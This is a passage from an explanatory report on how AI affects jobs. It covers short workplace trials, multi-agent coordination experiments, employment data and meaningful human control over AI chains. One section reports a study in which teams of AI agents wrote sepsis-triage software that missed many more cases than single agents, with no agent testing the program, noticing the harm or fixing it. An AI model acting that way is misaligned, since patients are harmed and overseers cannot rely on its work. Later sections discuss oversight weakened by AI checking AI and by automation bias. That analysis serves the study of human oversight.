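People kept working alongside AI in all of these studies, but a trial of a few weeks or months within existing jobs would probably produce that result whether or not their tasks were secure. Most trials end well within what Demirer and colleagues call the short run, before the firm redesigns any jobs.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that shows how completely a trial can hold a job's design constant. In August 2024 the company gave an AI agent to 302 of 647 customer service workers, chosen at random. The agent handled the chats that suited it while the worker supervised, and the worker dealt with the rest as before. Workers earned money for each chat that suited the agent, whether they or the agent handled it. The trial ran for 17 days and covered about 680,000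 chats, and the day after it ended Alibaba gave the system to everyone.

After that, the experiment had no comparison group, so it could not have measured the effect if Alibaba later asked each worker to supervise twice as many chats or found that some chats needed no supervisor. This problem is common because an employer who sees that AI works has little reason to keep it from half the staff. As a result, trials are most likely to end before a reorganization when the AI works well enough to prompt one.

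Small time savings spread across many jobs also take a while to change any one job. Regular Copilot users saved 3.6 hours a week, about an eleventh of a 40-hour week, so eleven of them together saved one person's week of work. But those eleven worked in different teams, so no manager could cut a position until the firm had moved tasks between people. That requires people to agree, and the need for agreement also kept the meetings unchanged.

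*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., in which some pairs had to use AI together by a set method while others used it however they liked. The researchers measured the quality of the documents and what participants thought of the experience, both of which can improve a great deal without any change in who does which tasks.

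If change comes in jumps, as the chain model predicts, a trial that ends before a jump would find that gains are modest and jobs are secure. The office trial used the 2023 and 2024 versions of Copilot, which mainly drafted and summarized on request. Repeating the trial with an agent that carries out a series of tasks might give quite different results, even in the same firms.

Short trials can also miss gains for people, since workers may need months to turn free hours into better work and customers need time to respond to lower prices. These trials are therefore biased toward finding little change, which looks like entrenchment because people start out with the tasks.

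A better test would choose whole offices or branches at random, let their managers redesign jobs around AI, and compare them over several years with offices that kept the old jobs. The startup experiment comes closest, since founders could reassign any task. But it lasted ten weeks, whereas AT&T needed two to three years to prepare a single telephone exchange for dial service.

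## Tests of whether AI agents can coordinate work

An employer may need years to redesign an office, but researchers can reorganize a team of AI agents in an afternoon and run the same job again. Their experiments test one reason to expect people to keep the most interdependent tasks: AI is still bad at fitting pieces of work together. If it stays bad at this, people might keep joining the pieces even where AI makes all of them.

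### How the tests work

In a typical test, several copies of an AI model share a task. One copy may plan the work and hand out the parts, the copies may message each other, or they may work separately until a program merges the results. Researchers then compare the team's score with a single agent's score on the same task.

A comparison between a team of agents and a single agent is fair only if both have the same computing budget. A model usually does better if it thinks for longer, so a team of four that beats one agent may have done so by thinking four times as much. But it isn't obvious how to measure the budget. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for every token it wrote. Members of a team often have to read the same instructions and history,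 so equalizing total tokens would mostly penalize the team for rereading. They therefore equalized only the tokens that the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning. Other researchers equalize the number of model calls or the cost in dollars.

These tests compare teams of AI agents with a single agent and don't include human teams. If one agent can do all the work, poor coordination between agents does little to protect human jobs, because the employer can use just that agent. Poor coordination matters more when the work is too large or urgent for one agent, or when the people involved want different things.

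### The 2025 results

Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because agents misunderstood each other, lost information at hand-offs or did not check the work properly. The failure rate alone is hard to interpret, since a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent. When agents worked without coordination, early errors grew by up to 17.2 times. But teams did better than one agent at financial analysis, which is easier to split into separate parts. According to Fortune (2025), a team with a central coordinator did 80 percent better, and a team working in parallel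 without one did 57 percent better.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that a team of AI agents helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15 of 16 further cases. But Yang and Shi point out that the statistical relationship behind it did not hold up under a stricter test, and Kim and colleagues do not present the rule as a general law. If the rule holds, employers will have less use for AI teams as models improve, because one agent will be enough for more of the work.

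### What 2026 models achieve

Most comparisons with equal budgets still favor the single agent. *PACE* (2026) lists several, including one with 23 models in which agents that debated an answer often did no better than a majority vote among separate attempts. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a single agent tied with a team even when the team had two to three times as much computing.

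Some of these ties may only mean that the task was too easy to show a difference between a single agent and a team. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight power systems, once as a single agent and once as a team. The team's plans cost the same as the single agent's in five systems and slightly more in the other three. A team cannot improve on the single agent's plan if that plan is already the cheapest possible.

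The clearest exception is *AgentRadio* (2026), a method that lets agents stay aware of one another's work during long tasks. One agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 32 percent of the tasks, while a team of four solved 62.1 percent at $19.45 per task. Keeping the best of six separate attempts cost nearly as much but solved only 37.9 percent, so most of the gain came from coordination. The team also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which solved 57.2 percent. The result fits Kim and colleagues' rule because a single Opus 4.6 agent solved so few tasks, but the rule would predict no gain for a team of Opus 4.8 agents.

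Teams also do well when agents can search in different places. The Chinese publication Huxiu describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws with about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the folders assigned to the separate agents. Inside those folders, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so coordination changed which flaws the agents found more than how many tokens they used per flaw.

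Anthropic concluded that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer. They have trouble treating each other as long-term colleagues who have their own goals and no boss.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Imas and colleagues summarize 2026 work by Ord and others as showing that adding more agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Companies add agents anyway because a single agent could take years to produce an answer.

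The largest example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, says that about 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, one agent at the same pace would need about a hundred years to use that many tokens.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, nevertheless gave them less than 10 percent of the credit in that interview and attributed the success mainly to a very strong general model. His estimate was about this one result, though Imas and colleagues cite it as if it covered recent breakthroughs in general. It was also a judgment rather than a measurement, since OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent.

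OpenAI has measured smaller teams, according to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time one takes, at double the cost. The pattern continues with sixteen agents, though a little less efficiently. Brown expects web research to be easy to divide among agents, mathematics fairly easy and a novel very hard.

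OpenAI gave agents little more than the ability to message one another, and they organized themselves into a hierarchy with something like middle managers. That is some evidence that AI can take on the coordinating role too. But OpenAI's researchers also find that agents in training easily fall into working separately instead of dividing the work, according to Imas and colleagues.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

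A team of agents can finish every part of a task and still produce something that a single agent would have rejected. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

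In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the program among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

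Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. These behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the recommender task.

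The agents may have been following instructions sensibly, since each had one part to write. Neither having them review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable fix was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. A similar arrangement worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.

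This supports the idea that somebody has to be responsible for the whole job, but in these experiments another AI agent had that responsibility. People still had to notice the problem and design the role, but designing a role once and reusing it for thousands of teams takes far fewer people than managing each team. The study covered only Claude models, and the best arrangement closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6 in the recommender task.

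### Agents that work for different people

All the agents on those teams had the same goal. In a company, departments compete for money and staff, and customers want things that the company would rather not give them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this by giving each simulated user a separate agent and making the users share something scarce. For comparison, a single agent served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome (for the clinic, the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced):

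| What the users shared | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30 | 64 | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 71 | 84 | 95 |
| Limited time to add code before a release | 81 | 92 | 97 |

Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. In the budget test, the share of GPT-5.6 agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen. In the clinic test, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on the shared notes and calendar.

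The fixes were mostly a few sentences of instruction. For the budget, a lead agent ranked the jobs by value. For the clinic, the researchers told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to finish the booking before ending the call. The agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. This makes the barrier look easier to overcome than the first column suggests, although a different fix worked in each setting and the researchers found each one by studying the failures. A single agent serving everyone might also have improved with the clinic instructions.

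Ju's simulations with 2025 models support the same conclusion. When agents had to divide a budget, staff or production capacity without coordinating, they failed every time. When an AI agent planned the work and reconciled conflicts, they mostly succeeded, but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, depending on the task.

Customers are harder to include because they reveal information late, change their minds and ask for things the rules forbid. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of agents in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The team had a planner that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. With equal budgets, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team also did worse in the two cases where Kim and colleagues' rule predicted a gain. With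 no budget limit, it matched the single agent at best, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team's poor design caused part of this. The planner never saw the specifications of the tools that the database agent used, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The models were also small or old, so the result is weak evidence about the best teams possible now. It also doesn't show that customer-service workers are safe, because an AI agent working alone did best.

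Single agents also have trouble working with someone else. Yang and Shi cite a test in which the success rate of GPT-4.1, an older model, was about 18 percentage points lower when a simulated customer controlled some of the equipment than when the agent controlled all of it. Simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so scores with real customers would probably be lower.

None of these experiments includes a regulator, a supplier with its own contract or a client who will sue if the work is wrong. Faster communication among AT&T's machines would not have made its regulators work faster or helped its customers learn to dial. An AI firm could coordinate its copies almost perfectly and still need people to deal with outsiders.

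### What would show that the barrier has fallen

In Imas and colleagues' model, output per agent keeps rising with the size of the firm once the measure of coordination passes 1. Researchers could test for this by giving teams of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies work whose parts depend on each other, and seeing whether each copy produces more in the larger teams. In OpenAI's figures, four agents finish a job in half the time one agent takes, so each produces half as much per hour as an agent working alone. But those agents were dividing a job of fixed size, and a larger team might do better with a larger job.

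People could lose their jobs long before AI passed that test, as the specialists did in the model. An agent or team of agents would only need to deliver whole projects as well as a human team and more cheaply, including handling changes of plan and dealing with the client, without a person assigning roles or repairing the result. Agents could waste some effort and still cost less than people. The AgentRadio team spent $19.45 on each task, which would pay for about 20 minutes of work at $60 an hour.

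Tests of whole projects come closest to measuring whether AI agents can coordinate work. The best known is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, but that score is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

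Even a high score on such an index would not fully show whether AI agents can coordinate work. A freelance project comes with a written brief and usually has one client, so someone has already done much of the coordinating before the work starts. A harder test would begin with a vague request from several people who disagree, and continue until they accepted the result and stopped asking for changes.

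## Employment and pay records

If AI is still bad at fitting pieces of work together, pay and headcount should have held up better in jobs made of tightly connected tasks than in jobs an employer can split. Employment records don't provide a direct test, because they don't measure how connected a job's tasks are. They do show how pay and headcount changed after machines took over part of a job.

### Two kinds of clerk

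The longest record is in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which covers 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They also rated the expertise each task required, counting a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary text and typical of one field.

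Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that remained | Mostly solving problems and making decisions | Mostly counting, stocking and weighing |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

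The explanation assumes that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job. Accounting clerks lost mainly their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people qualified for it, and pay rose while employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required the most knowledge, so almost anyone could do the rest. More people entered the occupation and pay fell.

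Average pay for a job can rise even if the people who held it in 1980 never got a raise. Suppose ten clerks in an office spend half their time recording transactions and half resolving discrepancies. Once software does the recording, the office needs only five clerks and keeps the five best, who already earned more. Average pay rises even if nobody's pay changes. Autor and Thompson think that both raises and changes in who holds the jobs played a part, but they can't reliably separate the two with their data. The number of jobs multiplied by hourly pay was about the same for accounting clerks in 2018 as in 1980, while it more than doubled for inventory clerks.

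The pattern holds across the 303 occupations. A rise of one standard deviation in required expertise went with about 18 percent higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent lower employment per decade. In contrast, occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had both about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment.

This is good evidence that the remaining tasks can gain value, but weak evidence about interdependence. Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation is what Garicano and colleagues call a strong bundle, and they do not model what holds its tasks together. Their theory fits four occupations badly, including telephone operators, because automation and trade removed most of the jobs and left little work that could become more or less expert.

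More recent employment data partly conflict with Autor and Thompson's results. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found that postings for highly exposed occupations fell 6.1 percent, according to King's College London. In Lund and colleagues' summary, only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted stagnant wages and job losses. Autor and Thompson found that such automation raised employment over four decades. Both findings could be right if employers cut jobs quickly while new workers take years to move into the simplified occupation. Autor and Thompson also assume that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly as its price falls, which may not be true of the jobs AI has affected so far.

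### Two people in the same job

Average pay in an occupation also hides differences between workers. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) give the example of two lawyers, one best at processing documents and the other best at dealing with clients. When AI takes over document processing, the first lawyer loses and the second gains.

Their model adds up the effect in two parts. Everyone in the occupation gets the same change from cheaper machine work. Each worker then gets a personal change in the logarithm of the wage, equal to

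share of time on the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

Suppose both lawyers spend a fifth of their time on documents. If the second lawyer's skill in the remaining tasks is 0.5 higher than their skill with documents, their pay rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or about 10 percent. If the first lawyer's skill in the remaining tasks is 0.5 lower than their skill with documents, their pay falls by about 10 percent.

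Nobody observes workers' skill at each task directly, so Freund and Mann inferred it from the wages and job changes of people in a long-running US survey. For example, a software engineer codes, and an economist codes and writes, so the wages of someone who has done both jobs indicate how good they are at coding and at writing. Freund and Mann then assumed that language models automate the tasks Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed. Under that assumption, people in the most exposed office jobs who specialized in processing information left and earned less, while those who were best at coordination and customer contact stayed and earned more.

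By June 2026 Freund and Mann had let prices adjust across the economy in their analysis, and their results had become less favorable. Moderate exposure raises pay on average, while high exposure lowers it. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Many of those who lose pay stay because AI has also lowered the pay they could expect in the jobs they would otherwise move to.

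The model reproduces the rise in US pay for social skills since 2000, which makes it more credible, but its results for AI are projections rather than records. Coordination becomes more valuable in these projections because the scenario leaves most of it to people. If AI agents learn to coordinate, the formula would also apply to the people who coordinate.

### Call centers and freelance work

Call centers offer a contrast because companies long ago separated customer calls from the rest of their work and sent many of them to outside firms. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had a lower headcount than a year earlier.

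The decline in call center jobs began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT arrived, then stalled or fell. Other office work kept growing, so a general slump is a less likely cause. Of the workers who move to another job, only 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

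In the Philippines, however, call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period came before the worldwide peak, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. AI may also be moving jobs there. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. If AI helps Philippine agents serve American customers, employment can grow in the Philippines while it falls worldwide.

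Freelance work is also easy to separate, since the client describes a job and receives a finished product. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all postings on Upwork between early 2023 and early 2025. But the share of postings for video and animation grew by about a third over a similar period. A client can hand off a video as easily as a blog post, so the difference probably comes from what AI could do at the time.

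*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) tracked occupations and tasks separately in 750 million Chinese job ads, and found that occupations exposed to AI shrank while their tasks survived in other jobs. Employers seem to have regrouped some of those tasks into different jobs, but the data would look much the same if ads had simply begun to list more tasks.

### Radiologists and managers

Radiology is the usual example of connected work that survived. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) reports a persistent shortage of radiologists in the United States and backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centers. The shortage persists even though the technology is available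 to hospitals. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator.

The article's explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes judging how urgent a case is and signing the report. That is consistent with entrenchment, but the aging population also needs more scans. Training a radiologist takes years, so growing demand would cause a shortage even if the tasks were easy to separate. The number of bank tellers also grew for years after cash machines arrived. The Swedish mammography trial has shown that AI can replace most second readings, and the shortage gives hospitals a reason to try this.

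Managers, whose work is largely connecting other people's work, did well before generative AI. In Autor and Thompson's data, managers and executives had the most expert tasks of twelve broad occupational groups. They made up 12.6 percent of employment in 1980, and their share grew by about one percentage point per decade, while the clerical share fell by almost as much. Managers' pay rose about 9 percent per decade after inflation, compared with 6 percent for all workers. These figures, which end in 2018, don't establish whether managers gained because their tasks are connected or because they are highly educated.

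### Junior and senior workers

The closest thing to a current test compares workers at different stages of the same careers, because senior people tend to hold the interdependent tasks, while beginners often do work that someone else assigns and checks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier.

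The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks. For workers over 40, employment grew faster where people use it mainly for assistance. Pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and stock.

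Connected work may have protected senior workers. The best support for this is that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that score high on an index of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, even after adjusting for education. The index combines measures such as required experience, resolving conflicts and coaching others.

However, employers did not dismiss young workers more often either. The gap came from hiring, while dismissals and resignations fell for both age groups. Some of the apparent protection for senior work may therefore be protection for anyone who already has a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this by finding that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the rate needed to replace those who left, but did not do the same with older workers. Starting pay for older recruits also rose slightly faster in exposed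 jobs than in other jobs.

### Interest rates, hiring cycles and slow adoption

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the youngest workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
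|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Interest rates don't explain the gap by this measure, but the measure relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Education explains about half of the gap. That half may be unrelated to AI, for instance if the pandemic damaged graduates' training, or it may reflect AI's effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach.

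The pandemic distorts the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and then lost about 30, so nearly half of the fall reversed the earlier gain. The gap was back at its old level by late 2022 and kept widening for more than three years, while interest rates leveled off and then fell. A temporary hiring slump should have ended by then.

The critics' evidence is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes several studies. Iscenko and Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after peaking in spring 2022, which is hard to reconcile with special protection for senior work. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that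 junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points and could be zero. The gap was 13 points in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms.

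Others think it is too early to expect much change. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that early use of generative AI had no detectable effect on the tasks European workers report doing. People may be fitting it into existing work, as the office trial of Copilot also suggested. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that employment in occupations that consist largely of carrying out tasks and are within AI's abilities fell by 11.5 percent relative to occupations where neither is true. But within a sector, the decline in execution-heavy work did not vary with firms' level of AI adoption.

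Unemployment figures can also miss AI's effects. In August 2025 the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reported that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.30 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.94 among the least exposed. Such figures usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate whom no company hired would not count as an exposed worker. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, which thinks AI is partly responsible.

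AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in exposed occupations, though by less than 19 percent. The evidence that connected tasks protected everyone else is weaker, because it uses age and experience as stand-ins for how connected people's tasks are, and it comes from a period when companies dismissed few people of any age.

### Where senior workers come from

Even if senior work is secure, fewer people may be able to reach it. If companies hire 19 percent fewer beginners and promote the same share of them, they will promote about 19 percent fewer people. The effect may already be reaching workers aged 26 to 30. In that group, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is 5 to 7 points, depending on the sample, and some of these workers are the people companies did not hire in 2023. Gans describes the same problem in a single firm, where a junior lawyer's job disappears because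 the senior lawyer's bundle of tasks is protected.

In Freund and Mann's 2025 results, the largest gains went to people who moved into exposed occupations after AI took over the information processing that had kept them out. Someone good with clients might also enter a profession this way, later and without having spent years on documents. That would work if the documents were only an obstacle, but not if reading hundreds of them is how a lawyer learns which clause will cause trouble.

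Companies may not notice a shortage of experienced workers for a decade, because each can recruit from its competitors instead of training its own. By the time pay for senior workers rises enough to make training worthwhile, automating their tasks will also have become more profitable.

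## What staying in the workflow does for human control

A shortage of experienced workers would also affect safety, because employers and regulators often count on an experienced person to catch AI's mistakes. People who keep interdependent tasks seem well placed to do that, though they could be present for every decision without controlling any of them.

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defined it by two conditions that could apply to any automated system.

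Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, even when circumstances change. Software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photos failed this condition because it relied on the snow in most of the wolf photos. It sorted the photos correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing then fails, however many people are involved, because no one meets both requirements.

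Human control doesn't require a person in the middle of the work. A data scientist who writes rules for excluding records before an AI chain starts may have more control than one who glances at the finished chart, provided the rules cover the cases that come up. Engineers can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it separate lanes, away from the pedestrians it can't handle. Control doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon controls it and is to blame for the result.

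### A post, a veto and knowledge

A worker who remains after automation may have a post, meaning a paid place in the workflow. They may also have a veto, meaning the authority and practical means to stop or change what AI does, and may know enough about the system and the case to tell when to use it.

A job in the workflow, the authority to veto its output, and the knowledge to judge that output often don't go together. A data scientist who has to approve a report within the hour, without seeing which records AI left out, can veto the report but doesn't know enough to judge it. A junior analyst who sees the mistake may have no authority to hold the report back. Meaningful human control requires people with both the authority and the knowledge, but they don't need a job in the workflow. Employment records show only who has a job, so they can't show whether people have this control.

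### Leverage and haste at the bottleneck

If people keep the bottleneck tasks, they have leverage because output depends on them. A firm can't ignore an accountant who refuses to sign. But that leverage also gives the employer a reason to look for a replacement, as cotton manufacturers did when mule spinners went on strike, and to rush people in the meantime.

If AI prepares ten times as many cases and the same people approve them, each approval gets a tenth of the time. In an invented example, 5 percent of the cases AI prepares contain a serious error. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a case catches 90 percent of the errors, and one who spends 5 minutes catches 60 percent.

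| | 20-minute review | 5-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases approved per hour | 3 | 12 |
| Missed errors per 1,000 cases | 5 | 20 |
| Hourly gain if the firm pays $10,000 for each missed error | $150 | −$1,200 |
| Hourly gain if the firm pays $1,000 and customers bear the rest | $285 | $960 |

The quick review is more profitable unless a missed error costs the firm more than $4,000. If customers bear most of the loss, the firm profits from quick reviews that do more harm than good, even though the reviewer keeps the job and the veto.

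In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. Having AI do a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but checking the result still takes human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check therefore widens. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, firms profit from using unchecked AI output because they collect the gains while others bear much of the risk.

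Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, both because firms hire fewer beginners and because existing experts help train their AI replacements by turning their own judgment into data.

The idea that AI's output is outgrowing people's ability to check it is a theory, and nobody has measured how fast the gap is growing. Checking work can be much easier than producing it. Catalini and colleagues point out that early uses of AI clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. The gap seems most likely to widen for long projects whose faults take months to appear.

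### What a check at the end misses

Under a cascade, a person may check only the final output of a long chain of AI tasks. Suppose a chain of ten tasks turns raw sales records into a report. In task two, AI mistakes a batch of refunds for duplicate entries and deletes them. It then does tasks three to ten correctly, totaling the remaining records, calculating growth rates, drawing charts and recommending that the company expand its best-selling product, which is also the one customers return most often. The person reading the report finds nothing wrong, because the figures add up, the charts match the text and the report doesn't show the deleted records.

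Each later task makes an early error harder to see. In an invented example, AI does ten tasks in a row and gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time. A person who checks only at the end catches 90 percent of the errors from task ten, 80 percent of those from task nine, and so on down to 10 percent from task two and none from task one. In 1,000 runs, AI makes about 100 errors and the person misses about 55 of them. Checks after every task that each caught 90 percent of that task's errors would miss at most 10, but they would use up the time saved by automating the chain.

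Catalini and colleagues warn that having another AI system check the tasks in between creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. A model that mistook refunds for duplicates may well approve their deletion when asked to review it. The warning probably applies less to checks with a definite answer, such as whether the refunds in the report match those in the company's accounts, but somebody has to think of running them.

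### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or recommends. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the computer, because they missed events it failed to report. They also followed its wrong advice even when their training and other instruments contradicted it.

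People may become worse at noticing an AI system's failures as it becomes more accurate, because they trust accurate systems, and people who trust a system more notice fewer of its failures. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that more capable AI systems are harder to supervise.

Fewer errors can get through overall even when the person checking the AI's work catches a smaller share of them. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the share of errors the person catches falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, missed errors drop from 20 to 8 per 1,000 cases. But the person now catches only 2 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 80, and gets little practice for the rare failure that matters most.

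When such a failure happens, the nearest person often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame and shields the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. The pilots made mistakes, but the cockpit's design and their reliance on automation had left them badly prepared.

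The tracing condition is a fairer way to assign responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision-avoidance systems, which pilots can override but normally obey in a split-second emergency. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the equipment will let them do the right thing, or to have others check it. If they have done so and the equipment still fails, the responsibility may lie with the designers, inspectors or mechanics.

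An employer could keep someone at the end of an AI chain mainly to have someone to blame, which would look like entrenchment in employment records.

### Two pilots in the cockpit
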